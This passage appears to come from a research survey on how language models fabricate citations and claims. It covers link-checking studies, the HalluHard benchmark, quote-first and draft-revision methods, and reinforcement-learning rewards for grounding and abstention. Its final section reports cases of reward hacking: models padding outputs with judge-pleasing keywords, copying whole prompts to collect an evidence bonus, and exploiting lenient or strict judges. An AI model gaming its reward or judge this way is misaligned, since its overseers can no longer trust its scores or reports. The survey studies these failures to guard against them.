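A link can fail because the page no longer exists or because the model made up the address. To tell these apart, the study's software requested each address. If that failed, it looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It classed the link as stale if it found a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. It didn't count "access forbidden" errors as failures, because many sites return them for any automated request.

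| System | Links per question | Failed links | Apparently invented links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Both agents, links pooled | – | 16.2% | 10.7% |
| Eight models with search, links pooled | 3.0–24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

The pooled rate of 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than the models with ordinary search did on average. Two agents with such different results are weak evidence that research agents in general invent more links. At each agent's rate, a typical Gemini report would contain about 15 invented links and an OpenAI report one or two. The study suggests that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but this couldn't be verified.

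The true rates could be higher or lower than the study's figures, although it presents them as lower bounds. Gaps in the archive would make the figures too high, because a real page that vanished before the archive copied it counts as invented. Other errors make them too low. For example, some websites return an ordinary page for any address, so an invented link to one of them appears to work.

Four of the OpenAI models had about 110 failed links between them, none with an archived copy. All the other systems had at least some stale links, as expected from a slightly outdated search index. According to the study, the four models may have written addresses without taking them from search results. That is plausible, but an added tracking code or another formatting quirk could also prevent a match in the archive.

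On a larger set of questions written by experts in 32 fields, the model that gave the fewest links also had the lowest failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7 links per question, of which 4.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3, of which 9.4% failed, and GPT-5.1 gave 46.4, of which 8.5% failed. These rates include stale links as well as invented ones. Claude's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a missing source could matter most.

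### Correcting the links

The study also released a tool called urlhealth, which lets a model run these checks on its own links and replace the bad ones. Three models used it on 435 of the expert questions:

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with it | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

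This is a large improvement, but the reported rates probably underestimate the remaining failures. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified links would add about one percentage point of failures for Gemini and two for each of the others. In a separate breakdown, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links were classed as dead or probably invented, four times the headline rate, but that figure covers all the links the model proposed and may include some it later dropped.

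The models also cited fewer links with the tool. GPT-5.1 went from 46.4 links per question in the earlier run to 11.1, and Claude went from 28.3 to 18.4. Far fewer than half of the earlier links had failed, so most of the missing ones must have worked. The tool may not have caused the drop, since the two runs differed in other ways, and an answer may not need 46 links. But a developer who adds a tool like this should check whether the model also drops good citations.

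A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

A simpler approach is to stop the model from writing addresses. The system can number each page it retrieves, have the model cite the number, and then replace the number with the page's address. This makes invented addresses impossible, though a page can still go offline later. The study recommends something similar, restricting links to pages the agent has visited. Neither this approach nor urlhealth confirms that the page supports the sentence, so a model could replace a dead link with a working but irrelevant one.

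### Whether the source supports the sentence

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims attached to them. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions, each after reading the previous answer, so every conversation has three answers. Except in programming, each answer must cite sources for its factual claims.

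The checking software takes up to five claims from each answer and searches for the cited source, searching again if it finds too little evidence. It can open whole web pages and PDFs, then passes up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text to a model that judges the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support what the answer attributes to it. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

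These are the hallucination rates without and then with web search for the two models tested both ways:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

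HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists hallucination rates of about 30% with search for both GPT-5.2 and Claude, but in the detailed results only Claude's rate is that low. The averages also mix two units, because the programming rate is the share of answers that use a nonexistent package, function or argument, while the other rates are shares of claims. With programming excluded, search lowers the average from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 71.5% to 30.6% for Claude.

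Search helped much more with finding real sources than with describing them accurately. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. Subtracting these from all its hallucinations leaves the claims that cited a real source for something the source didn't support. Their share was 47.2% without search and 46.2% with it. For Claude, the same calculation gives a fall from 45.4% to 22.6%.

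Claude's better result may partly reflect its choice of sources. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. An encyclopedia page is easier to read and summarize correctly, but it may be a weaker source for a claim about a particular experiment. A model could therefore get a higher support score while citing less authoritative sources.

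More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, although it was higher at medium effort than at low. Claude's error rate stayed near 45% at every setting, but the number of different references it gave rose from 734 to 1,073, so its longer answers left readers more false claims to find.

The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgments about support, in a sample of just over 120 claims. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgments, so some cases are hard even for people who have read the papers.

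### Quoting before writing

One way to avoid unsupported claims is to make the model collect its evidence before it writes. The procedure is:

1. The model copies the passages that bear on the question, each with its source and date.
2. Software confirms that every quotation appears word for word in that source.
3. The model writes the answer from the quotations alone and cites one for each claim.
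4. If no quotation answers part of the question, the model states that the documents don't settle it.

The software check takes very little computation because it needs no model, and it catches any quotation the model has made up. Fan and colleagues add that a quotation found in the cited source is evidence that the model drew on that source. In the Porto plant example, the model would have to copy a sentence about a "Tarnbrook Foods plant", which makes it harder to attribute the €30 million to the wrong company.

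Two results described earlier suggest that quoting helps: those from Du and colleagues' recitation method and from the extracts that Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q. However, the gain from the extracts was small, and neither group tested the whole procedure.

Quoting requires the model to go over the documents once more and write out the quotations. As with recitation, the model may leave out something the answer needs, such as the heading that gives a figure's year. It is safer to copy the surrounding sentences too, and to keep the original documents available to recheck. Quoting doesn't help the model judge whether a source is reliable, because it can quote the press article's 640 accurately even if the figure is wrong.

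### Verifying and revising a draft

Other procedures let the model write freely and then correct the draft. Two methods had established this approach by 2023. RARR writes questions about a draft, searches for evidence that answers them, and edits only the parts that the evidence contradicts. Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions that test its draft, answer them separately, and revise the draft to match the answers. Its basic form uses no outside sources.

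*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* points out that RARR assumes supporting evidence exists. No such evidence exists for the Porto budget, so a system that always looks for a better figure might replace €18 million with €30 million. It should instead delete the claim and report that the documents give no cost.

The ConflictScore and DeerFlow tests described earlier showed that revision can correct many errors, but it also made a few right answers wrong and left many false conclusions uncorrected.

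How much correct content a revision destroys depends on how many errors the draft contained. Suppose that a report has 60 claims, and that the checker catches 80% of the unsupported ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. If the system deletes everything flagged, the expected results are:

| Unsupported claims in the draft | Bad claims deleted | Good claims deleted | Unsupported share afterwards |
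|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (5%) | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1.2% |
| 6 (10%) | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2.4% |
| 18 (30%) | 14.4 | 4.2 | 8.7% |

In the first row, where the draft is fairly good, deleting flagged claims removes more than twice as many good claims as bad ones. The system should therefore reread the source when a claim is flagged, and delete the claim only if it finds no support. Automatic deletion is easier to justify for a bad draft, but the revised report still has more errors than the good draft had before checking.

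### Using a second model

A second model can check each claim in the draft. Its prompt should include the claim and the cited source but not the drafting model's reasoning, which might bias it toward accepting the claim.

Such checkers are useful but far from perfect. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, SemanticCite, a 2025 system, is 84% accurate at classifying whether a source supports a claim. CiteGuard, which checks whether a citation belongs with a claim, scores 68%, close to the human score of 70%. CiteAudit, which verifies references, is 97% accurate on artificial test cases but only 90% on real ones, which are a better guide to what a user should expect.

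Giving the checker the full source may matter more than which model it uses. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with SAFE, an older method that reads only the short snippets in search results. Their judge agreed with people about whether claims were supported in 87.9% of cases, and SAFE did in 81.8%. The gap is only seven or eight claims, so it could be partly chance, but a snippet can't confirm a detail in a table or footnote that it leaves out.

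This checking is cheap compared with human work. The searches for about 120 claims cost roughly $0.11, and the whole process cost about a third as much as having an OpenAI model search the web for each claim. The human annotators needed about five minutes per claim, or around ten hours in total.

A second checker helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If two checkers each miss 20% of unsupported claims independently, only 4% of those claims will get past both. If they miss the same claims, the second adds nothing. Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but both models can still make the same mistake if they read the same false page. When a source's reliability is in doubt, the checker needs access to other sources. Similarly, the agent in *DRNoise* did better when it had to cite two underlying records.

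### Why a model repeats its own mistake

A model that rereads its draft without anything to compare it to is likely to approve it. If a faulty memory led the model to write that Tarnbrook employs 365 people, the same memory will make 365 look right when the model checks the draft. The model may also treat its earlier claim as evidence, as it may in a long chain of reasoning.

Conversations in the HalluHard test give some indirect evidence of this. For questions that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers, and 3–20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their earlier mistakes. But later questions may also have been harder, and most wrong references did not recur. In programming, the rate fell as conversations narrowed from broad requests to specific problems.

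Suppose that 80% of a draft's claims are right. A check is informative only if it approves right claims more often than wrong ones, as these invented rates illustrate:

| Check | Right claims approved | Wrong claims approved | Chance that an approved claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rereads only its draft | 95% | 85% | 82% |
| Model compares the draft with the documents | 90% | 20% | 95% |

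Nearly everything passes the first check, so passing it raises confidence by only two points. Both rows can use the same model, because the benefit comes from the documents.

Chain-of-Verification has the model check its draft by answering test questions with the draft hidden. This prevents the model from simply copying its earlier claims, but the method can't supply a fact the model never learned.

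Models may be better at rejecting something wholly fictional than at correcting details about something real but obscure. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about invented artworks and research papers but guessed about real, little-known ones. A model checking its own work might therefore catch an invented paper but still approve a false statement about a real one.

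Self-checking is more useful when the model already has the information it needs to find the mistake. For example, it can recalculate 47 divided by 365, or detect that a summary gives 421 employees where the table above it gives 412. But to check whether €30 million is the cost of the Porto plant, it has to reopen the web page and read which company built the plant.

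## Training models to rely on evidence and to abstain

Checking finds errors after a model has written them, while training can make them rarer. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, which makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

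Most recent work on document questions uses a form of reinforcement learning known as GRPO, or a close relative. The model attempts each question several times, and every attempt gets

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

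### What a reward for the answer leaves out

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can't separate these two attempts at the Tarnbrook headcount:

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The annual report for 2025 gives 412 employees on 31 December 2025. | 412 | 1 |
| The annual report for 2023 gives 365. Companies like this grow by about 13% in two years, and 365 × 1.13 is about 412. | 412 | 1 |

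In the second attempt, the model made up a growth rate that happened to lead to the right answer. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*. The expected reward depends only on the answers, so two models that give the same answers equally often earn the same reward, however much one of them makes up in its reasoning.

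Over many questions, guesses like this one will mostly fail, so answer-only training will discourage them. But it won't discourage methods that ignore the documents and are still usually right, such as answering from memory. Lee and colleagues add that a wrong answer is just as ambiguous as a right one, because the reward is the same whether the model lacked knowledge or followed a distractor.

### Rewarding the helpful passage

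To counter the distractors in NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues add a Rationale-Aware Reward to the reward for a right answer. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compares that part with a reference passage to determine whether the model gets the extra reward.

The training questions come from a public Nvidia data set. Each has a hint, a distractor, both or neither. The distractors are of the same three kinds as in NoisyBench. The researchers removed questions that closely resembled those in the test.

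The table gives scores with hard distractors present. The rows for all 11 tests show the paper's harmonic means, and the rows for the three document tests show ordinary averages of its published scores.

| Model | Tests | Untrained | Better prompt | Fine-tuning | Answer-only reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All 11 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Documents | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
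| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | All 11 | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | Documents | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | All 11 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Documents | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

For Qwen3-4B, the answer-only reward added 6.9 points and the extra reward only another 1.9. On the document tests, the extra reward raised two models' scores by about two points and lowered the third's by more than three. For Qwen3-30B, a better prompt did almost as well as both rewards together. The method may well reduce distraction, and Lee and colleagues found fewer distracted chains of reasoning as training went on, but its benefit for document questions looks modest.

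With random documents, the extra reward raised Qwen3-4B's average from 38.1 to 44.6, based on the harmonic mean of the eleven scores the paper lists. The paper gives the second figure as 55.5, which is its most striking result. The corrected gain is still good, but less than half the size of the reported one.

Fine-tuning on the same data usually made the models worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. The result is specific to this data set, since fine-tuning worked well against repetition bias in Schuster and colleagues' much narrower task.

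### Finding evidence in long contexts

Answer-only rewards have a second weakness when a question needs several passages. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, treat the model as first selecting passages and then answering from them. They prove that the learning signal for selecting one needed passage is at most

p(1 − p) × δ × P(the other passages that make it useful are already selected),

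where p is the chance that the model selects this passage and δ is the most the passage can add to the reward.

The question about Tarnbrook's headcount in four different years needs four annual reports. If the model selects each one independently with probability p = 0.1 and answers correctly only with all four, the last factor is 0.1³, or 0.001. With δ = 1, the signal is at most 0.09 × 0.001, or 0.00009. Rewarding the model directly with one point for each needed passage would add a signal of 0.09, a thousand times as much. The problem is much smaller for a model that already finds evidence well, because at p = 0.9 the last factor is 0.73.

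Paying for needed passages alone would teach the model to select everything. Chen and colleagues therefore use an F-score, which combines precision and recall and here gives recall more weight:

F = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

If the model lists ten passages and three of them are among the four it needs, precision is 0.3, recall is 0.75 and F is 0.58. Listing all the passages in a collection of 100 gives perfect recall but an F of only 0.17. With A equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

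A + 0.1 × F + 0.9 × A × F.

A right answer earns 2 points with perfect evidence and 1 point with no evidence, so a lucky guess still earns half as much as a well-supported answer. A wrong answer with perfect evidence earns 0.1 points.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with this reward scored 88.9 on questions about long texts (RULER-QA) and 46.5 on a broader test (LongBench v2), compared with 73.2 and 39.8 after answer-only training.

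Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Copy Less, Ground More* that reasoning models copy long stretches of the prompt into their reasoning, and copy more as the context grows. As the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also appeared in the prompt rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Copying can help, as the recitation remedy described earlier suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more of the evidence and less of everything else when it answered correctly.

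Their reward, GEAR, is

reward = A + 0.1 × (overlap with the evidence) − 0.3 × (overlap with the rest),

where overlap is the share of the reasoning's three-token sequences that appear in that part of the prompt. A right answer always earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the overlap terms matter most among attempts that are all right or all wrong, where an answer-only reward teaches nothing.

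The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems of up to 32,000 tokens. These are their average scores on five tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Untrained | Answer-only reward | With the evidence bonus | With the bonus and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

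Every model did worse when trained with the bonus alone than with answer-only training. A model can earn the bonus by copying the whole prompt, which contains the evidence, and on one test the 35-billion-parameter model's reasoning doubled from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. The penalty alone also did worse than answer-only training, presumably because it discourages useful copying too.

Both methods need training questions with labelled evidence. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues pick a few passages, have a model write a question about them, and check that those passages are enough to answer it. They don't describe checking that the rest of the document lacks the answer. If another passage also contains the answer, the model is penalised for using that passage, even though it is good evidence. Neither reward depends on whether a passage is true. A data set that labelled the press article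 as the evidence for Tarnbrook's headcount would train the model to copy 640.

### Checking each claim in chemistry

The largest reduction in invented claims comes from chemistry, where software can check much of what a model writes. Li and colleagues studied Chem-R, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about molecules. Their program extracts claims about functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. It counts a claim as fabricated if the group appears in none of the molecules in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer (if there is one).

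In one case, Chem-R produced exactly the right molecule after reasoning about nitrogen atoms that the molecule doesn't contain. When the task was to turn a description into a molecule, 41% of the answers were exactly right, and about three in ten of those came with at least one fabricated claim. Right and wrong answers had almost the same amount of fabrication.

Across twelve tasks, the share of fabricated claims changed as follows over successive stages of training:

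| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| General model, before training in chemistry | 34.7% |
| After fine-tuning on worked chemical reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning with checked claims | 4.3% |

The reward in the last stage is

One training reward is 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer + 0.4 × (1 − hallucination score/100) + 0.2 × verified claims, where the answer term counts only if no claim is fabricated.

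One fabricated claim therefore cancels the whole reward for a right answer. The last term rewards naming groups that are actually there, so the model can't maximize its reward by making no claims. This term counts at most five groups and ignores repeats, so the model can't increase its reward by padding. Accuracy on the tasks didn't fall.

The last stage also gave the model 80,000 more training examples, and Li and colleagues didn't test training on those examples with an answer-only reward. The extra training is an unlikely explanation, though, because the earlier answer-only stage didn't change the rate.

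Another experiment explains why a reward for answers had so little effect on the claims. Replacing correct group names in the reasoning with wrong ones made 5.1% of Chem-R's right answers wrong, compared with 41.3% when the same kind of change was made in the question. The model apparently took most of its information from the question, so a false claim in its reasoning seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one.

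The 4.3% figure is tentative because it comes from one training run on one model, and the program that scored the result also supplied the reward. That program recognizes only a fixed vocabulary, and the researchers did not measure how many claims it misses. The model also wrote out the complete answer during its reasoning more often, in 22% of responses, up from 14%. A claim counts as supported if it fits the model's own answer, so a model can score well by settling on a molecule early and then describing it accurately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a shortcut rather than better reasoning.

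Open text is harder to check than molecular structure. Software can check whether a molecule contains a carboxylic acid by matching structures, but there is no such test for "Tarnbrook is expanding quickly", and even checking "412 employees" requires a date and the right company. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tries the nearest equivalent for text. It splits the reasoning into sentences, uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports each one, and adds the result to the reward for a right answer. Unlike structure matching, this check can be wrong. It also raises the question of how to score sentences such as "I should look at the 2023 report next", which aren't errors but which no document could support.

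### Paying for abstention

If abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, training removes it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compare two rewards:

| Response | Two-level reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a model attempts a question twice, abstaining once and answering wrongly once. With a two-level reward, both attempts earn −1, so neither has an advantage. With a three-level reward, abstaining earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so abstaining has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If the second attempt is right instead, abstaining has an advantage of −1. The three-level reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model can answer.

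They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, and got these results on its test questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward prevented about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. On HotpotQA, which wasn't used in training, it prevented only about two for every right answer lost. Wrong answers fell from 37.0% to 14.9%, and right answers fell from 62.9% to 52.3%.

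Changing the reward for abstaining moves the balance. Under the penalty rule for wrong answers described earlier, a reward of zero for abstaining and −1 for an error makes answering worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right. The same arithmetic gives the thresholds for the other rewards that Wei and colleagues tried on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
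|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best. But they measure success as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also values abstention at zero. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score 51.6, and the one trained with zero would score 49.2. Someone who deploys a model for medical records could reasonably prefer the +0.5 model.

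TruthRL teaches a model when to answer but doesn't teach it which source to use, so like the penalty rule it gives full credit for a correct answer from memory. The researchers also tried three forms of reward for reasoning quality, and none improved the results, so evidence that such rewards help is mixed.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward both skills. Their model must decide whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. If so, it quotes the key evidence and answers. If not, it warns that the evidence is insufficient, after which it may still offer an answer from memory. The reward has four levels:

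| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Wrong decision about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correct warning that the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correct decision to answer | 1.5 + C |

C measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the reference texts. An answer from memory gets no extra reward, so training does not encourage the model to rely on memory.

This reward slightly favours answering. If the evidence is sufficient with probability q, the expected reward is 0.5 + q(1 + C) for answering and 0.5 + (1 − q) for warning. Answering is better when q is above 1/(2 + C), which is one-third if C is 1.

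Zhao and colleagues created the training data with five retrieval methods. For each method, they made sure that half of the examples contained the evidence, and in the other half they replaced it with distractors. A model trained only on perfect evidence and random distractors could learn to tell the two apart by topic.

These results are for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. TrustAlign and ARENA are earlier training methods.

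| Training | HotpotQA: answered correctly | HotpotQA: missing evidence recognized | QASPER: answered correctly | QASPER: missing evidence recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 84.1% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |

TrustAlign made the model refuse almost every HotpotQA question. ARENA made it answer too readily, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence. GRACE best balanced answering and abstaining, though its gain on HotpotQA's unanswerable questions was only about 11 of 204. On QASPER, it lost 4.6 points on answerable questions and gained almost 33 on unanswerable ones. The balance was worse with Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, GRACE raised that model's correct answers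 from 27.4% to 88.9% of the answerable questions but lowered its recognition of missing evidence from 89.2% to 44.6%.

A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it quotes the right evidence. When the researchers changed GRACE to reward only exact matches to the reference texts, the model answered 92.6% of HotpotQA's answerable questions correctly, slightly more than before, but the overlap between its quotations and the right evidence fell from 70.4% to 21.8%.

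The method needs labelled evidence for every training question. The researchers tested only small models, once each, and treated a question as unanswerable whenever its labelled passages were missing, even if another retrieved passage contained the answer.

### Satisfying the judge instead of the evidence

A model in training learns to do whatever earns the reward, including exploiting the judge's mistakes. This happened with GEAR's evidence bonus, which counted overlapping words. Model judges are harder to predict than a word count. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge rewarded short openings with no reasoning after them.

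*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can score well for factuality with a detailed, true answer that has little to do with the question. This can happen even when the judge is accurate. For example, a model asked what the Porto plant will cost could give the headcount from the annual report, and every claim would be supported. The FACTS test guards against this by separately checking whether an answer meets the request, and a training reward needs such a check too.

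A judge that is too strict causes the opposite problem. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model judge with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of the questions and got the other 3.6% wrong. The rules probably rejected right answers that were worded unexpectedly, so abstaining was the safest response.

A judge's accuracy before a model is trained against it is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Suppose a judge catches 95% of invented numbers but only 20% of subtle misattributions. If nine in ten errors are invented numbers, it catches 87.5% of all errors. Training against it will remove the invented numbers first, leaving mostly misattributions, of which it still catches only 20%. The reward rises throughout training, so it doesn't show that the judge is catching a smaller share of the remaining errors.

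*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports an obvious case of a program exploiting the judge. The program repeatedly rewrote a model's prompt to raise its score. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, and the program began wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39.

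Scoring the trained model with judges not used in training is a partial safeguard. Wei and colleagues had three models grade TruthRL's answers on CRAG, and the resulting error rates were similar, between 18.2% and 20.2%. But judges can make the same mistakes, so people should also check a sample of the answers against the documents. Where an exact check is possible, such as the word-for-word check of quotations described earlier, it is a safer reward than a judge's score. The model could still quote a real but irrelevant sentence, so the reward must also depend on whether the quotation supports the answer. Checking that in open text usually requires a judge again.
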